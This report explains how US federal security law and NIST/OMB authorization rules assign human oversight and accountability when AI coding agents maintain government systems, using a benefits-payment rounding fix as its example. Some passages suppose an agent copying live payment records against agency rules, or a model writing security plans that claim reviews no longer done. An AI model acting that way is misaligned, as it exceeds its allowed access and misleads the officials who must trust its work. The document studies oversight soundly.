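# Human oversight and accountability rules for AI coding tools in US federal information systems

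## How federal agencies authorize software, and what AI coding tools do

A United States federal agency may run an information system only after a senior government official has formally accepted the risk of running it. Agencies call that decision an authorization to operate (ATO), and the person who makes it the authorizing official. The decision is based on a long catalogue of security and privacy safeguards, many of which require people to do something. For example, someone has to approve a change before it goes live, and someone has to be accountable for the actions recorded in a log.

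Most of the documents that set up this arrangement date from 2004 to 2018, when programmers wrote the code. AI tools now write and test code, and in some setups they also release it. Federal rules on human oversight of these tools are mostly general software rules, which agencies must apply to a kind of author the drafters did not have in mind. A smaller set of rules about AI supplements them.

### Systems, impact levels and controls

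The law defines an information system as any distinct set of resources that an organization uses to collect, process or share information. These resources include staff, equipment and money as well as technology. A system is federal if an executive agency uses or operates it, or if a contractor operates it on the agency's behalf. The authorization boundary marks which components a single authorization covers.

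Agencies rate each system by the harm that a security failure could do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that writes the government's technical security rules, set the scale in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004). An agency considers three kinds of failure: a loss of confidentiality (the wrong people see information), of integrity (someone improperly alters or destroys it) and of availability (people cannot get at it when they need it). It rates the potential harm from each as low, moderate or high. Low means a limited adverse effect, such as a minor financial loss. Moderate means a serious adverse effect, such as a significant financial loss, or significant harm to individuals short of death or life-threatening injury. High means severe or catastrophic harm, which can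 include loss of life.

Suppose an agency runs a system that calculates monthly benefit payments for 400,000 people. The system holds personal data. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, advises in *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (Circular A-130) that such systems should generally rate Moderate or High for confidentiality. The agency chooses Moderate for confidentiality, Moderate for integrity because wrong payments could add up to a significant loss, and Low for availability because a payment run can wait a day. The highest of the three ratings sets the overall level, so the system is rated Moderate.

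The invented system also has a bug. Each payment is the sum of three parts, and the program rounds each part to a whole cent before adding them. For a recipient whose parts come to $210.334, $95.334 and $40.334, the program pays $345.99, but rounding only the total would give $346.00. The developers ask a coding agent, an AI tool that can edit files and run commands itself, to fix the bug.

The overall level determines which safeguards the system needs. NIST lists these safeguards, called controls, in Special Publication 800-53 and gives each a code. CM-3, for example, deals with controlling changes to a system. A control enhancement is an optional or stricter addition to a control, with a number in brackets, as in CM-5(4). Each of the three levels has a baseline, the set of controls that apply by default. Agencies then tailor the baseline to the system by adding or substituting controls,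 so two Moderate systems can have somewhat different controls. Circular A-130 requires agencies to justify any change to the baseline in the system's security plan. Cloud services have a separate route through FedRAMP, a government-wide program that assesses them so that agencies can reuse the results.

### The seven steps

Rating a system and choosing its controls are two steps in a longer process, which NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) lays out in seven:

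1. Prepare: the agency assigns roles, settles how much risk it will tolerate and draws the authorization boundary.
2. Categorize: it rates the system and its information by the impact of a loss.
3. Select: it takes the matching baseline and tailors it to bring risk down to an acceptable level.
4. Implement: it puts the controls in place and describes how they work in this system.
5. Assess: it checks whether the controls are in place, work as intended and produce the desired result.
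6. Authorize: the authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk to the agency, to individuals, to other organizations and to the nation is acceptable.
7. Monitor: the agency keeps checking the controls, records changes to the system, analyzes their effect on risk and reports on the system's condition.

NIST expects agencies to follow the steps in order the first time through, but lets them return to earlier steps, for instance when a team develops software in short cycles. An agency with strong enough monitoring can also move a system to ongoing authorization, which replaces the expiry date with continuous monitoring and periodic review.

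The rounding fix comes during the Monitor step. The benefits system already has its ATO, and nobody would normally seek a new one to change a few lines of arithmetic. Whether the existing authorization still describes the system after the change depends on people noticing and recording what changed.

### Which rules bind an agency

Statutes rank first, and the main one here is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which only Congress can amend. Executive orders rank next, and the president uses them to direct agencies within the limits of statute. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is a recent example.

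Another executive order, dated September 29, 2026, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their official documents. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, and it directs the president's science adviser to propose legislative language for a new definition. Congress would have to pass that language to change the statute.

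OMB's circulars and memoranda form the third level. They bind agencies, but OMB can withdraw them as easily as it issued them, so a duty based only on a memorandum is less durable than one based on FISMA. In early 2026, for example, OMB memorandum M-26-05 rescinded two earlier memoranda on the security of software that agencies buy. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), describes the result as a move away from a standardized, government-wide approach.

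The Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), mandatory standards that NIST writes and the Secretary of Commerce approves, come fourth. They are hard to rank strictly. They fall below OMB policy in that they cover narrower, technical matters, but their force comes from statute, and FISMA does not provide for waivers. NIST's guidelines, including the Special Publication 800 series, come fifth, and an agency's own policies come last. Agency staff must follow those policies, which can be stricter than the higher rules but cannot exempt the agency from them.

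The fifth level matters most for coding tools because the controls that assign tasks to people are in a guideline. A NIST guideline binds agencies only when a higher-level document requires them to use it, and two documents do so for SP 800-53. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, requires every agency to adopt the SP 800-53 baseline that matches its system's level. In Circular A-130, OMB states that agencies "must apply NIST guidelines unless otherwise stated by OMB" and requires them to use the seven-step framework. Neither FIPS 200 nor this part of the circular covers national security systems, which have their own rules.

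Although the guidelines are binding, OMB accepts that two agencies can apply the same one in different ways and both comply. One agency might read "review the change" as a line-by-line reading by a second programmer, and another might read it as a check of test results. Each might have an arguable case unless the control's wording or a higher rule settles the matter. The exact wording of a control therefore matters a lot when a machine does part of the work.

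FIPS 200 requires agencies to use the most current version of SP 800-53, so NIST can change what is mandatory by revising its catalogue, without amending the standard. Agencies then have up to a year to comply, but under the circular, new systems and existing ones undergoing significant change must comply as soon as they go into use. If NIST added a control about coding agents to the Moderate baseline, the hypothetical benefits agency would have to adopt it, or justify tailoring it out, within about a year.

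So far NIST has moved more slowly. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which had "AI" in its name until October 20, 2026, is meant to produce overlays, which are ready-made adjustments to the controls for particular kinds of system. The planned set includes overlays for AI assistants, single agents and groups of agents working together. When it was renamed, the project still listed all of these as proposed use cases, and it offered an annotated outline only for the overlay on predictive AI. Existing requirements stay in force while NIST works on new ones, so for now agencies must fit coding agents into controls written for software in general.

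### Three ways to use an AI coding tool

A coding assistant suggests code, and a person accepts or rejects it. In the benefits example, a developer opens the file with the payment calculation and starts to retype the faulty line, and the tool proposes a corrected version. The suggestion takes effect only if the developer accepts it. The developer also runs the tests and submits the change.

A coding agent does more of the job. The developer describes the bug, and the agent searches the files for the calculation, edits it, writes a test with the $346.00 case, runs the tests and reads the results. If a test fails, it edits the code again. The agent works in a loop in which a language model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the output to propose the next step. The developer can set the tool to ask permission before each command, or let it finish without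 asking and then read the change.

The same kind of agent can also run unattended in a build and release pipeline, the automated chain that assembles a program, tests it and installs it on live servers. There, an event such as a new ticket starts the agent. If a benefit recipient's complaint becomes a ticket at night, the corrected code may be calculating payments by morning. A person sees the code before it goes live only if someone has built a human approval step into the pipeline.

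These differences depend more on how a tool is set up than on which product it is, since the same underlying model can be used in every set-up. ATARC's *The New Logic of Innovation* (2026), written by federal and industry staff in a personal capacity, makes a similar distinction. In its "assisted" stage, the AI cannot take consequential actions without a person's direct review and approval (human-in-the-loop). In its "agentic" stage, agents work on their own within set limits while a person supervises and can step in or shut them down (human-on-the-loop). The paper describes the assisted stage as the ideal state for the federal government, yet its roadmap is largely about moving agencies past that stage.

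Human-in-the-loop means that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Human oversight is broader and means that people can supervise, stop and correct a system, with or without approving each action. The tools do not fit neatly under either term. A developer who lets an agent run commands freely, then reads the whole change before submitting it, approves the result but not each step. That may be enough for a rounding fix in a test copy of the system, but it would be a poor choice if one of those commands could reach the live payment records.

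### What the tools can do in late 2026

The best-known measure of how much work an agent can do unaided comes from the research group METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that the model behind the original ChatGPT managed tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours, according to the Faster, Please! newsletter's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

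Recent estimates are imprecise. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test set, leaving too few harder ones to measure it against. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports continued fast gains that are getting harder to measure. Models did worse where success was a matter of judgment. METR staff scored evaluations that the models had designed and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

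Ramez Naam makes a stronger objection to the measure itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that agents there handle much shorter tasks than the benchmark would suggest. He argues that benchmarks favor work that a computer can mark right or wrong, and that real work is messier. This seems right as far as it goes, and work on an old government payment system is probably messier than most. But his objection counts more against having an agent rewrite such a system than against having it make a small repair.

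Fixing the rounding error might take a programmer an hour, and a test can check the answer to the cent, so it is the kind of job current agents do well. But the test cannot establish whether $346.00 is the amount the law requires. Some benefit rules might call for rounding each part separately. Under such a rule, the old code was correct and the agent's change introduced an error, even though every test passes.

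## Who answers by law for a federal information system

Under federal law, who answers for a faulty rounding fix in the benefits example depends on how it fails. If the agent's change exposes payment records to outsiders, that is a security failure, and FISMA determines who answers for it. If the change applies the wrong rounding rule but gives no one unauthorized access, the benefits statute governs the mistake, and the officials who run the benefits program answer for it.

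FISMA's main list of duties is in section 3554 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Federal agency responsibilities*. It starts with the agency head and goes down to "all personnel".

### From the agency head down

The agency head is responsible for protecting information and systems in proportion to the harm that unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction could do. This includes systems that a contractor runs on the agency's behalf. If the benefits agency paid a company to run its payment system and the company's developers used a coding agent, the agency head would have the same duty as if the developers were civil servants, whatever the company owed under its contract. The head must also ensure that the agency follows NIST's standards, OMB's policies and the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) security directives. A 2018 amendment added to these requirements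 orders that exclude or remove risky suppliers' products, which could include an AI coding tool.

Senior officials come next, and must secure the systems that support the operations under their control. For the payment system, this is probably the executive who runs the benefits program. That executive has to assess the risk, decide how much protection is appropriate, carry out policies that reduce the risk to an acceptable level at reasonable cost, and test the controls periodically. The authorization to operate, which formally accepts the risk, comes from OMB and NIST policy and is not mentioned in Section 3554. Under that policy, only government personnel may authorize a system.

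The agency head must delegate to the agency's chief information officer (CIO) the authority to ensure compliance. The CIO designates a senior agency information security officer, who must have "professional qualifications, including training and experience", have information security as a primary duty, and head an office with the resources to do the job. The clause plainly describes a human official. It sets no comparable requirements for the people who write or review code.

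The agency must also have enough trained personnel to comply with the law. Congress set no minimum number, so an agency that replaces half its programmers with coding agents does not automatically break this rule, but it would if too few people remained to run the security program.

Finally, the agency head must ensure that "all personnel are held accountable" for complying with that program. A coding agent is not personnel, but if a developer starts one and it copies live payment records into a test system against agency rules, the agency can hold the developer accountable. If the agent was running unattended overnight, the responsible person might be whoever built the pipeline, whoever approved its permissions or whoever owns the system. The statute does not specify which of them is accountable, so the agency must do so in its own program.

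### The CIO's approval of technology purchases

Two other statutes give the CIO a say before an agency acquires a coding tool. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 created the modern CIO position and required agencies to weigh the costs and risks of technology investments before committing money. The government is now rewriting its purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and the *FAR Overhaul* text directs planners of technology purchases to follow the act's investment rules and OMB's Circular A-130.

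The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014 (FITARA) bars large civilian agencies from signing a contract for information technology until the CIO has reviewed and approved it. The CIO can delegate this approval only for smaller investments, and only to someone who reports directly to the CIO. Alternatively, an agency may approve contracts through a governance process in which the CIO takes full part.

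So a person must approve the purchase of a coding agent. But FITARA approval covers the contract, and much of what matters about these tools changes after the contract is signed. A vendor might add an unattended mode to a coding assistant the agency already pays for. With no new agreement, the CIO would have nothing to approve under FITARA, and the agency would have to catch the change through its FISMA program.

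### Where the statute wants machines

Section 3554 allows agencies to use automated tools to assess risk and to detect, report and respond to security incidents. It requires them to use automated tools when they periodically test security controls.

Congress wrote these clauses in 2014, probably with vulnerability scanners in mind. But the section does not define "automated tools", and an AI agent that probes a system for weaknesses fits the ordinary meaning. When an agency uses such tools for risk assessment and testing, it must follow NIST's standards and guidelines. It also has to test the controls of every system in its inventory at least once a year. An AI agent that tested the payment system nightly would help meet that duty, but the agency would remain responsible for the quality of the testing.

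Some steps in incident response seem to require a person. An agency must notify Congress within seven days of having "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a major incident has occurred. Software can collect the evidence and draft the notice, but somebody has to reach the conclusion on the agency's behalf, and officials face consequences if it is wrong.

The section does not require a person to write or read code. Its closest requirement is that the agency's program address security throughout each system's life cycle. Under FISMA's text alone, the benefits agency could let an agent write, test and release the rounding fix without anyone looking at the change, as long as its officials had assessed the risk of doing so and reduced it to an acceptable level. The duties to approve changes and review code come from NIST's controls, which FISMA makes binding without listing them.

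Congress has not rewritten these clauses for AI. The Government Publishing Office's March 2026 copy of section 3554 lists amendments in 2015 and 2018 and none since. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) of 2023* (2024) reported favorably on a bill to modernize the law, and the House's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2024* accompanied a House bill. Both bills lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

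A narrower 2026 proposal, the AI INSIGHT Act, would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, help civilian agencies secure the AI agents on their systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The bill's sponsor, Representative Matt Van Epps, said agencies would be able to see which agents are on their networks, limit each agent's access, monitor its actions and shut it off. As described, the bill addresses human oversight but would not require a human to approve an agent's actions.

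### Yearly evaluations and sanctions

Section 3555 of the U.S. Code requires someone outside this chain of officials to evaluate the agency's security program every year. The agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, does the evaluation or picks an independent auditor to do it. An agency without an inspector general hires an outside auditor. The evaluators test a representative subset of systems, and the results go to OMB, which summarizes them for Congress.

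Because evaluators test only a sample of systems, one that coding agents maintain could go untested under this section for years. When they do test it, they have to judge whether the agency's practices are effective, which is a harder test than whether the paperwork is complete. For example, if a reviewer approved 300 agent-written changes in an afternoon, an inspector general could report that the review was ineffective even if every approval was properly logged.

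Section 3554 requires accountability but specifies no penalty, so it is less clear what happens to an official after a bad report. Under section 3553, the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, OMB's director oversees agency security. The director can enforce compliance through budget powers in the Clinger-Cohen Act, for example by recommending less money for an agency's technology or restricting its use of existing funds. Those measures hurt the agency more than the person who made the mistake. Individuals mostly face ordinary civil service discipline, from a reprimand to removal, and political pressure to leave.

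The best-known case is the breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds the records of federal employees. In November 2014 OPM's inspector general reported that 11 systems were running without a valid authorization and advised the director to consider shutting such systems down, but OPM kept them running. In summer 2015 the agency disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The director resigned that July, and the CIO retired in February 2016, shortly before a scheduled appearance at a House hearing. The government and a contractor paid $63 million to settle lawsuits over the breach.

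That result came only after one of the worst breaches in the government's history. The earlier finding about missing authorizations had not been enough. An official who carelessly approves an agent's work, with no visible harm, probably risks little more than a critical paragraph in an audit. But the general criminal laws against false statements can apply to an official who falsifies the record of a review.

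### Work reserved for government employees

FISMA assigns responsibility but does not specify how much of the work an official can delegate. A separate body of law reserves some work for federal employees. Under the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 (FAIR Act), a function is inherently governmental when it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The definition covers the use of discretion in applying government authority, including judgments about "monetary transactions and entitlements". It normally excludes gathering information and giving advice.

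The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011), part of OMB, turned this definition into two tests in its Policy Letter 11-01. A function is inherently governmental if it meets either one. A function meets the first test if by its nature it exercises sovereign power, such as arresting a person. It meets the second, which concerns discretion, if whoever performs it commits the government to one course of action when at least two were available, unless existing guidance both sets the acceptable range and subjects the choice to meaningful oversight by officials.

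The letter also covers contractors who only advise. A contractor's involvement can be so extensive, or its draft so close to final, that the official has no real decision left to make, and the official's approval does not fix this. The letter calls such an approval a "rubber stamp" when the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot evaluate the draft independently or consider alternatives.

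*Subpart 7.5* (2026) of the FAR puts the doctrine into the purchasing rules. Its examples of reserved functions include determining agency policy, controlling the disbursement of public funds, and accepting or rejecting a contractor's products. Before buying services, an agency must determine in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental.

The doctrine looks likely to survive the FAR rewrite. The *FAR Overhaul* text keeps the subpart nearly unchanged, but its example of determining policy now includes only the "application" of regulations, while the older text includes their "content and application". The FAR Council (2026), which maintains the regulation, included Part 7 in a package of proposed rules in June. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the council issued a second set of proposals in September and has yet to issue the final set.

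The FAR does not list writing software as either a reserved or a borderline function, and contractors write a great deal of federal code. In the benefits example, a contractor could correct the rounding but could not decide whether the statute calls for rounding each part of a payment or only the total. That is a decision about how the law applies to people's entitlements, even though the difference is one cent.

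### Does the doctrine reach software?

Read literally, these rules limit contractors. The stated purpose of Subpart 7.5 is to keep contractors from performing inherently governmental functions, and it applies only to contracts for services. The FAIR Act requires agencies to list government work that private companies might do. Agencies have also used computers to calculate payments for decades, and it would be odd to say the computers were unlawfully disbursing public funds, since they applied rules that officials chose. On this view a coding agent resembles a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's text into instructions a processor can run. Hardly anyone reads a compiler's output, yet no one thinks the compiler has taken over a government function.

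The opposing argument starts with the definition, which does not mention contractors. It says that some functions require performance by federal employees, and neither contractors nor software are federal employees. The policy letter's reasons also apply to software. The letter calls for government action to result from the "informed, independent judgments" of officials who are ultimately accountable to the President and bound by laws on employee conduct. An AI model cannot lose a contract or pay damages, as a contractor can, so it should not make a decision that a contractor is not accountable enough to make.

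The compiler comparison is also inaccurate, because a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the program it translates. A coding agent told to "fix the rounding" may have to choose between two meanings, and the choice can determine what people receive.

The second argument seems stronger for official decisions, though it relies on the reasons behind the doctrine, and the procurement rules do not require an agency to apply those reasons to its own tools. It does little to restrict coding itself, because if contractors may write federal software, even a broad version of the doctrine would let an AI agent write it. The difficulty is code that settles a policy question before any official has noticed the question.

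In 2016, well before coding agents existed, Arkansas hired a software company to automate the assessment of disabled patients' needs. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) reports that the algorithm cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". The federal contracting rules did not apply because Arkansas is a state, but the same thing could happen in a federal benefits system, where a few lines of code that look routine can contain a rule about who gets care.

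In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that officials may generally delegate their decision-making power to subordinates, but not to outside parties unless Congress has clearly allowed it. Software is not a subordinate, and it is not quite an outside party. If a court saw the agent as an official's tool, it would find no delegation, but if it saw a vendor's model as making the decision, it might look for permission from Congress. FISMA's clauses on automated tools could arguably supply that permission for testing and risk assessment, but they do not mention accepting a risk on the government's behalf.

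Legal scholars have mostly discussed AI in benefit decisions and rulemaking, where the stakes for individuals are plainer than in software maintenance. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that studies federal procedure, raised concerns in its *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI could fully or partly displace human decision-making and discretion. ACUS also commissioned a survey of federal AI use, *Government by Algorithm* (2020), from researchers at Stanford and New York University. According to ACUS, the survey also examines how these uses bear on nondelegation, due process and the courts' review of agency decisions for arbitrariness. The Center for Progressive Reform points out a gap in the older scholarship on arbitrariness review, which assumed human decision-makers.

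Supporters of delegating more to AI can point to *Assessing Automated Administration*, in which Coglianese and Lai stress that public administration already suffers from well-documented human error and bias, and that AI tools promise more accurate, consistent and faster decisions. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideal official. But the doctrine of inherently governmental functions does not depend on who performs better. A company with far more expertise than an agency still may not make the agency's policy. Better performance is therefore a stronger reason to take an AI tool's advice than to let it decide without a change in the law.

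In rulemaking, advice can be hard to distinguish from a decision. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* describes an AI tool called SweetREX, which the Department of Government Efficiency used to review more than a thousand of the housing department's regulatory sections. The tool reportedly wrote all of the deregulatory rules at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Under the FAR, a contractor may help to develop regulations, but officials must determine what they contain. Officials who approve text they had no time to examine have not really determined its content. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports experts' view that using AI to cut regulations could also expose agencies to greater legal risk.

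The benefits agency could have the same problem with its code. A programmer who understands the payment calculation and an official who knows the benefits statute can question the agent's fix and reject it. If both have left the agency, whoever approves the fix depends entirely on the agent, and under Policy Letter 11-01 that kind of approval would not be enough for a contractor's work.

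## The authorization decision and the official who signs it

OMB's Circular A-130 and NIST's risk management framework both require a senior government official to make the authorization to operate decision and do not allow the official to delegate it. Many other tasks in federal security rules could fall to either a person or a program. NIST's framework also encourages agencies to automate most of the work that leads up to the decision, so an AI tool could write nearly everything the official reads.

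### From the package to the decision

NIST divides the Authorize step into five tasks, R-1 to R-5. Suppose the benefits agency is replacing its payment system, and a coding agent wrote most of the new one.

In task R-1, the system owner, the official responsible for building and running the system, assembles the authorization package. The security and privacy plans describe the controls and how they work in this system. The assessment reports give the assessors' findings on whether the controls are effective. A plan of action and milestones lists known weaknesses and the resources and dates for fixing them, and an executive summary covers the main risks. The authorizing official can ask for more, such as a contingency plan, but the standard contents do not include the source code. Because the payment system holds personal data, the agency's senior privacy official also reviews the package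 before anyone accepts the risk.

In Task R-2, the risk determination, the authorizing official or their designated representative studies the package with the agency's security and privacy chiefs and determines how much risk the system poses. Officials who manage risk across the agency can add facts that the system's team may not know, for example that two other programs depend on the payment records.

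The agency responds to those risks in task R-3. If the assessors found that the coding agent's account could read live payment records, the system owner could remove that access. The assessors would then check again and add the new result to their report without changing the original one. Alternatively, the authorizing official could accept the weakness, which would stay in the report while the agency watched for anything that made it more serious.

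In task R-4, the official authorizes the system or refuses. The decision document states the outcome, the terms and conditions that the system owner must follow, an end date or review schedule, and any events that would prompt an earlier review. If the official refuses, a new system may not start and a running one must stop. The official can also withdraw an authorization later, for instance if the owner breaks its terms. NIST has separate forms of decision for controls that several systems share and for using a system that another agency has already authorized.

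Task R-5 is to report the decision and any serious weaknesses to other officials, so that the agency can look at the risks of all its systems together.

### What only the official can do

CA-6, the control on authorization, is in the Low, Moderate and High baselines. CSF Tools' *CA-6* reproduces its text, which requires an agency to assign a senior official as authorizing official, ensure that this official authorizes the system before it starts operating, and update the authorization at a frequency the agency sets. NIST specifies that the official must be a federal employee in its explanatory discussion, not in the requirement itself, on the ground that authorization is a federal responsibility. OMB states the rule explicitly in Circular A-130: "only Federal Government personnel may serve as an authorizing official."

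NIST allows only the authorizing official to accept risk, and the official cannot delegate that acceptance to other officials in the agency. A designated representative may do all of the official's other work, including the risk determination in R-2, but may not make the authorization decision or sign the document.

The rules exclude an AI tool from making the authorization decision because it is not a person or a federal employee. It also cannot be the designated representative, because NIST defines that role as an organizational official. Read very literally, the ban on delegating to "other officials" does not itself cover software, which the drafters presumably never considered.

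OMB requires authorizing officials to oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the work it supports, and to be senior enough to understand and accept its risks. DoD Cyber Exchange's *Authorizing Official/Designated Representative* lists knowledge of computer networks, security architecture and the authorization process among the core requirements for the Defense Department's version of the role. NIST's FAQ (2021) bars the system owner from being the authorizing official, to avoid a conflict of interest. The manager responsible for building the benefits agency's system with a coding agent therefore could not accept its risk.

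If the authorizing official and the privacy official cannot agree on how to protect the data, the head of the agency decides. Under OMB's circular, an authorization carries over to a new authorizing official only if that official signs a new decision. The new official first reviews the decision document, the authorization package and the monitoring records, and signs if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the official can set new terms or start a reauthorization.

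### What software may prepare

According to a footnote in NIST's framework, the objective is to automate every component of the package. The table shows how much of each task software can do. Its last row, M-6, comes from the Monitor step and covers ongoing authorization.

| Task | Work that software may do | Part that stays with a person |
|---|---|---|
| R-1, package | Generate the plans and reports, keep them current and send them to the official | The system owner submits the package and answers for it |
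| R-2, risk determination | Gather and display information about the system's security | The official or representative determines the risk |
| R-3, risk response | Recommend fixes and track them | The official or representative chooses a response, but only the official can accept risk |
| R-4, decision | Deliver the decision and its terms | The official decides and signs |
| R-5, reporting | Distribute and store the records | The official or representative reports to other officials |
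| M-6, ongoing authorization | Watch for trigger events and alert the official | The official determines whether the risk is still acceptable |

The drafters were probably thinking of compliance databases, which can copy a setting from a server into a report. A language model can write an entire security plan, and its sentences may be wrong even when they read well. If asked how the payment system controls changes, a model might write that a second programmer reviews each one, because many plans say so, even though the team stopped doing this months ago. NIST's framework has no separate rule for this kind of tool, so the protection against such errors is the assessment. Assessors must have access to the system as well as its documents, so they can compare the plan's claim with the change records.

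That protection weakens if software also performs the assessment. NIST allows tools to generate assessment reports and calls for manual assessments where the tools do not produce enough information. For Moderate and High systems under ongoing authorization, the information given to the official must come from a source that meets the agency's independence requirements. The authorizing official decides how much independence an assessment needs.

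NIST describes an assessor's independence mainly as freedom from conflicts of interest, and an AI model has no financial or career interest in the result. But if the same model writes the code, drafts the plan and assesses the result, a misunderstanding in the first job can carry over into the other two. An official could reasonably ask for a different model to do the assessment, though different models can make the same mistakes. For a system that pays 400,000 people, a human assessor who had no part in building it seems safer.

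### Authorization without an end date

Under ongoing authorization, the official reviews the system at set intervals and after certain events instead of setting an end date. Only a system that has had a full initial authorization qualifies. OMB requires the official's formal approval for the switch, and NIST requires a new decision document.

NIST's guidance on these decisions states that a tool may convey the terms of an authorization "as part of an automated authorization decision." The phrase probably refers to how a tool records and delivers a decision that the official has made. A broader reading would let software renew an authorization by itself whenever its measurements stayed within limits, but the surrounding text makes that reading hard to defend. The official remains responsible for "explicitly understanding and accepting" the risk, must review the information on schedule, and,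 if the risk is still tolerable, must acknowledge accepting it.

Ongoing authorization can leave the official with very little to do. The agency chooses how formal the acknowledgement has to be, so it could be one click on a dashboard. Between scheduled reviews, the system runs on the official's last decision until a trigger event occurs, and software rather than a person may detect that event. If the agency sets its thresholds badly, a coding agent could rewrite half of a payment system over six months without the official receiving an alert.

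A common trigger is a significant change, which NIST defines as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Installing a new application, processing personal information in a new way or modifying a control can qualify, but only if it is likely to have that effect. Agencies set their own criteria. The one-cent rounding fix would not normally qualify. Replacing the programmer who reviews changes with a second AI agent probably would, because the official relied on that review when accepting the risk.

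NIST expects agencies to handle most changes through monitoring, without a new authorization. That suits coding agents, which can produce many small changes a day. But someone then has to notice when the small changes add up to a large one, and NIST leaves each agency to decide how.

### What the official accepts when AI writes the code

An authorizing official accepts the risk of operating a system and does not vouch for each line of its code. When people wrote the old payment system, the official relied on evidence about their development process, such as test results, code reviews and scans for known flaws. NIST counts these development checks as control assessments, and agencies can reuse the results when they seek authorization. The same approach works for a coding agent. The official accepts that producing software with the agent and these checks leaves a tolerable risk.

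The evidence may go out of date faster, though. A team of programmers usually changes gradually, but a vendor can replace the model behind a coding agent overnight, and results from the old model apply less to the new one. Also, if reviewers used to read 20 changes a week and now receive 200, the plan's statement that a person reviews every change might still be true, but the reviews are probably much shallower. The official would then have accepted a smaller risk than the agency now faces.

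Terms and conditions are probably the official's best way to deal with this. For the payment system, the official could use them to require a named developer to approve each release, bar the agent from live payment records, and require a review whenever the vendor changes the model. If the owner ignored these terms, the official could withdraw the authorization.

The official could also begin by authorizing the system for a short period of testing in its real environment, before all the controls are in place. NIST allows this, although it does not allow interim authorizations. It suggests restricting such tests, for example by adding extra logging and limiting the number of users. The benefits agency could let the agent maintain one part of the system for 60 days, count how many of its changes the team had to reverse, and then decide whether to let it maintain the rest.

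An official who signs the authorization accepts only security and privacy risk and does not approve the agent's interpretation of the benefits statute.

### Whether the signature is a formality

A skeptic might call the authorization decision a formality. The official is a busy executive, the package can run to hundreds of pages, and AI may have drafted the plan, the assessment report and the summary. Perhaps nobody has read the whole package or any of the code it describes. Signing it would then closely resemble the "rubber stamp" that OMB's procurement office warned about in contractors' work.

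The worry predates AI, since contractors were drafting authorization packages from templates long before language models could. When OMB revised Circular A-130 in 2016, the notice in the Federal Register (2016) described a shift away from viewing security and privacy requirements as "compliance exercises", which suggests that some agencies had been treating them that way.

The objection is probably right about how some officials behave, but it leaves out the purpose of the signature, which is to make one person, with a budget and a job to lose, answerable for a risk that the vendor, the developers and the system owner might otherwise blame on one another. Whoever drafted the package, the official or a representative selects the assessors and approves their plan, and the official can demand more evidence, impose terms or refuse to sign.

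They are of little use, however, to an official who cannot tell a good package from a bad one, and AI makes it harder to tell. Missing sections and text copied from another system used to be signs of a careless team, but such a team can now use AI to produce a complete, polished plan in an afternoon. The official therefore needs evidence from outside the text, such as a sample of change records, a demonstration that the agent cannot reach live data, or a conversation with the assessors. NIST notes that the official may need such conversations to understand the risk thoroughly.

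An official who skips all of that and signs technically complies with CA-6 but does not understand the risk, although NIST and OMB both expect the official to. It may be a long time before anyone notices. At OPM, systems kept running without valid authorization even after the inspector general reported the problem.

AI could also help a conscientious official. A model could compare this year's plan with last year's, or list the controls whose evidence is more than six months old. Few executives have time to do either by hand. The official would have to check some of the answers, but checking them is a better use of an hour than skimming 300 pages.

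### Reforms under way

The officials now pressing for change mostly complain that compliance is slow. Speaking about AI tools for cyber defense in July 2026, Nick Polk, OMB's branch director for federal cybersecurity, said compliance burdens were keeping agencies from getting advanced capabilities when they need them, MeriTalk reports. OMB is working with agency CIOs to find the bottlenecks. Polk's reported remarks include no proposal to change who authorizes a system.

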